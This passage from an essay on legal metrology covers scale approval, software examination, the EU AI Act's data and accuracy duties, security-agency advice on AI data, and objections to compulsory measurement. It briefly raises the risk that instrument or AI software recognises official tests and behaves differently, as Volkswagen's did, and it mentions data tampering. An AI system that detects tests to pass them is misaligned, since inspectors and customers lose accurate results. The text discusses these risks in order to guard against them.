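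In type approval, an independent body tests a specimen of a new shop scale design, including how it behaves in heat, in cold and near electrical interference. In verification, an inspector or an approved manufacturer tests each scale with known weights before anyone uses it for trade. A seal then protects the parts that could change the result. It may be a lead or plastic tag, or a software counter that goes up whenever someone changes a setting. Inspectors later repeat the test, normally every two years for shop scales in Germany.

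The law also sets the permitted error. For a typical European shop scale that displays weight in 5-gram steps, the limit at 1 kg is 2.5 grams when the scale is new and 5 grams in use. The shopkeeper owns the scale and gains if it reads high, but doesn't choose the test weights or the limits. An inspector who finds a broken seal can take the scale out of use without proving that anyone cheated.

These checks depend on the approved instrument and the one on the counter behaving alike. Software makes that harder to guarantee, because an update can change every scale of a type overnight without anyone physically adjusting them. WELMEC, the association of European legal metrology authorities, publishes an advisory guide for examining the software in measuring instruments, the *Software Guide* (2026). Examiners who run into problems with the new edition may use the 2025 one for another 18 months.

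Machine learning raises a further difficulty because examiners can't tell what a neural network will do by reading it. *Fundamental vocabulary in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, calls this "black-box" problem a challenge for any regulatory framework. OIML already uses the term "dynamic module" for software whose behaviour depends on parameters that may change during use, and it notes that such a module may use AI. If a scale's model updated itself every week and an inspector came every two years, the scale would run about 104 versions between inspections, and the inspector would test one of them.

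The cautious solution is to freeze the model at approval and examine every update as a new version. An inspector can then test a scale with a known weight, without understanding its software. This works well for scales because weight is a single quantity and the inspector can test the whole range, but less well for a camera that estimates the volume of gravel piles, which vary in more ways than an inspector can test. Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests, so inspectors also have to consider that a scale's software might recognise official test weights. To check for this, they could buy a bag of apples as ordinary customers and reweigh it on another scale.

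According to WELMEC's *Guide on Evaluation of Purely Digital Parts* (2026), European rules let examiners evaluate the digital part of a fuel pump or similar instrument separately, but that part can't carry the official metrology marking. Only a complete instrument can, or a sub-assembly where the law provides for one. Software that calculates litres therefore can't be sold on its own as an approved meter.

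Legal metrology governs how good a meter must be if a company uses one, but whether the company has to measure at all generally depends on other laws.

### What AI law requires

Most of the detailed duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Two of the Act's articles deal most directly with data and accuracy.

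Article 10, as the EU adopted it in 2024, covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also state what the data are supposed to measure, examine where they came from, and identify gaps that could prevent compliance. The article does not require the data to come from instruments, so a developer could train a system on model output that met these standards.

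Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also guard against people who tamper with training data or craft inputs to cause errors. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The European Commission must also work with metrology authorities and others to encourage the development of ways to measure accuracy.

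Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires anyone to keep taking physical measurements. Suppose a water company trains an AI system on ten years of pressure readings and then removes half the sensors to save money. Article 10 applied to the training readings, and Article 15 does not specify how many sensors the company must keep. The company would still have trouble defending the system's declared accuracy if it had nothing to compare the estimates with, and Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on the system's performance after sale. The Act therefore creates an indirect reason to keep measuring, but it does not specify how many instruments to use or how often to calibrate them.

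These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

Specialists disagree about whether the Act's high-risk duties apply to measuring instruments. Moni, Peters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Viability of On-Device Language Models in Legally Controlled Measuring Instruments*, connect AI in utility meters with the Act's list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. NMi, a company that certifies instruments, suggests in *Legal Metrology in the Age of AI Regulation 2024/1689* (2025) that instruments covered by the EU's measuring instruments directive may fall outside the high-risk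 category. NMi's reading seems right for a meter used only for billing, but a gas meter that uses AI to detect leaks and shut off the supply looks much more like a safety component.

### Advice from security agencies

On 22 May 2025, the NSA, other US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which gives voluntary recommendations for protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the guidance concentrates on untrustworthy data suppliers, maliciously altered data, and "drift", in which new data gradually stop resembling the training data. The recommended steps include checking that sources are reliable and accurate, tracking provenance and signing trusted revisions.

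The advice would help the road authority deal with an intruder who edits its temperature database, but would be much less useful for a broken fan in the station's shelter. Watching for drift also misses changes that don't show in a model's inputs, such as the denser snow in the water agency's basin.

### Objections to compulsory measurement

The most common objection is cost. SOFF estimates that sustaining the basic network in all 77 of the poorest and smallest countries would take an additional $50 million a year, or about $650,000 per country. Weather and climate disasters caused $318 billion in losses worldwide in 2024, according to Swiss Re figures in the WAM report, but better forecasts could have prevented only part of that. SOFF's steering committee asked for a study of the economic benefits in October 2025, so the fund was still developing its economic case at that point.

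A uniform rule can also require the wrong measurements. One weather balloon over the Pacific improves forecasts far more than one over Europe, where there are many others, so requiring the same spacing everywhere would waste money. GBON and Part 75 both leave the heaviest duties where an error would matter most. GBON avoids most of the waste by setting a low minimum, and Part 75 lets small gas- and oil-burning units calculate their emissions from fixed factors instead of running a monitor.

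Surveillance is a serious objection to required measurement when it records what people do. An electricity meter that reports every fifteen minutes can show when a family gets up, goes out and comes home. In 2009 the Dutch Senate refused to make such meters compulsory, largely because of privacy. A law can often require less detail. A monthly total is enough for a simple bill, and a meter at the substation can check the total for a whole street without showing which house used the power. Weather stations and smokestack monitors hardly raise the problem, so limiting what governments measure in homes for privacy's sake doesn't justify leaving factories unmeasured.

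Established manufacturers can gain from strict rules. If approving a new meter costs $200,000, a company that sells 100,000 of them pays $2 per meter, while a start-up that sells 1,000 pays $200. Rules that require a particular technology do even more harm, because they shut out better instruments invented later. Regulators can instead require a level of performance and allow any device that passes the test. This removes the bias towards old technology, but the start-up still has to pay for the test.

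The hardest objection to these rules is that a state that can oblige others to measure usually also runs the national standards laboratory, the weather service and the official statistics, and may want to be the only source of data. From 2008 the US embassy in Beijing published readings from an air monitor on its roof, and these often contradicted the official account of the city's air. In 2012 a Chinese vice-minister told foreign embassies to stop publishing such data, but the US embassy continued. In March 2025 the US State Department stopped sharing air-quality data from its embassies around the world because of a lack of funds.

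Laws can reduce the danger by protecting other people's right to measure and publish, and by giving the official laboratory a budget and a director that ministers can't easily change. International comparison also helps, because a national laboratory that misstated the kilogram would soon get different results from laboratories in neighbouring countries. The air in one city can't be checked as simply, so its residents need someone other than the government to own a monitor.
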